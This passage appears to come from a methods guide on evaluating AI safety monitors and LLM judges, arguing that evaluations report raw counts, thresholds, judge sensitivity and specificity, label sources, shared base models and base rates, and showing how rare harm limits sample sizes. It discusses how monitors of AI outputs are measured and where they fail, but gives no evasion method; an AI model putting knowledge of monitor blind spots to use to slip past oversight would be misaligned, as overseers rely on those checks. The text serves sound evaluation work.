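An evaluation of a monitor should give the number of harmful and safe outputs, how many of each the monitor flagged, and the threshold, because percentages alone can mislead. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but both are shares of all 270 responses checked. The other published figures imply 195 harmful and 75 safe responses, so the judge missed 13.3% of the harmful ones and flagged 13.3% of the safe ones. Counts also show how uncertain a perfect score is. The judge in the medical study caught every unsafe response, but there were only about eight, so the result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

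The evaluation should also say whether its false alarm rate is per window, per response or per conversation.

An evaluation should also report where its labels came from. If a judge supplied them, the evaluation should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity on outputs from the monitored model, with confidence intervals, and identify which outputs people labelled. It should also report whether the monitor and the judge share a base model or training labels. If it corrects its figures for judge error, it should name the method and state whether the intervals include uncertainty from the calibration set. A comparison of two systems should give the judge's error rates separately for each system.

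Finally, the evaluation should give the share of harmful outputs in the test set and the monitor's flag rate on live traffic. When harm is rare, no single sample can supply every figure. Measuring a recall of 95% to within three percentage points takes about 200 harmful outputs, and if 100 exchanges per million are harmful, a random sample would need two million exchanges to contain that many. Evaluators therefore have to measure recall on a test set built to contain harm, but they can measure precision on live traffic by having people review every flag, which means 595 flags in the opening example.
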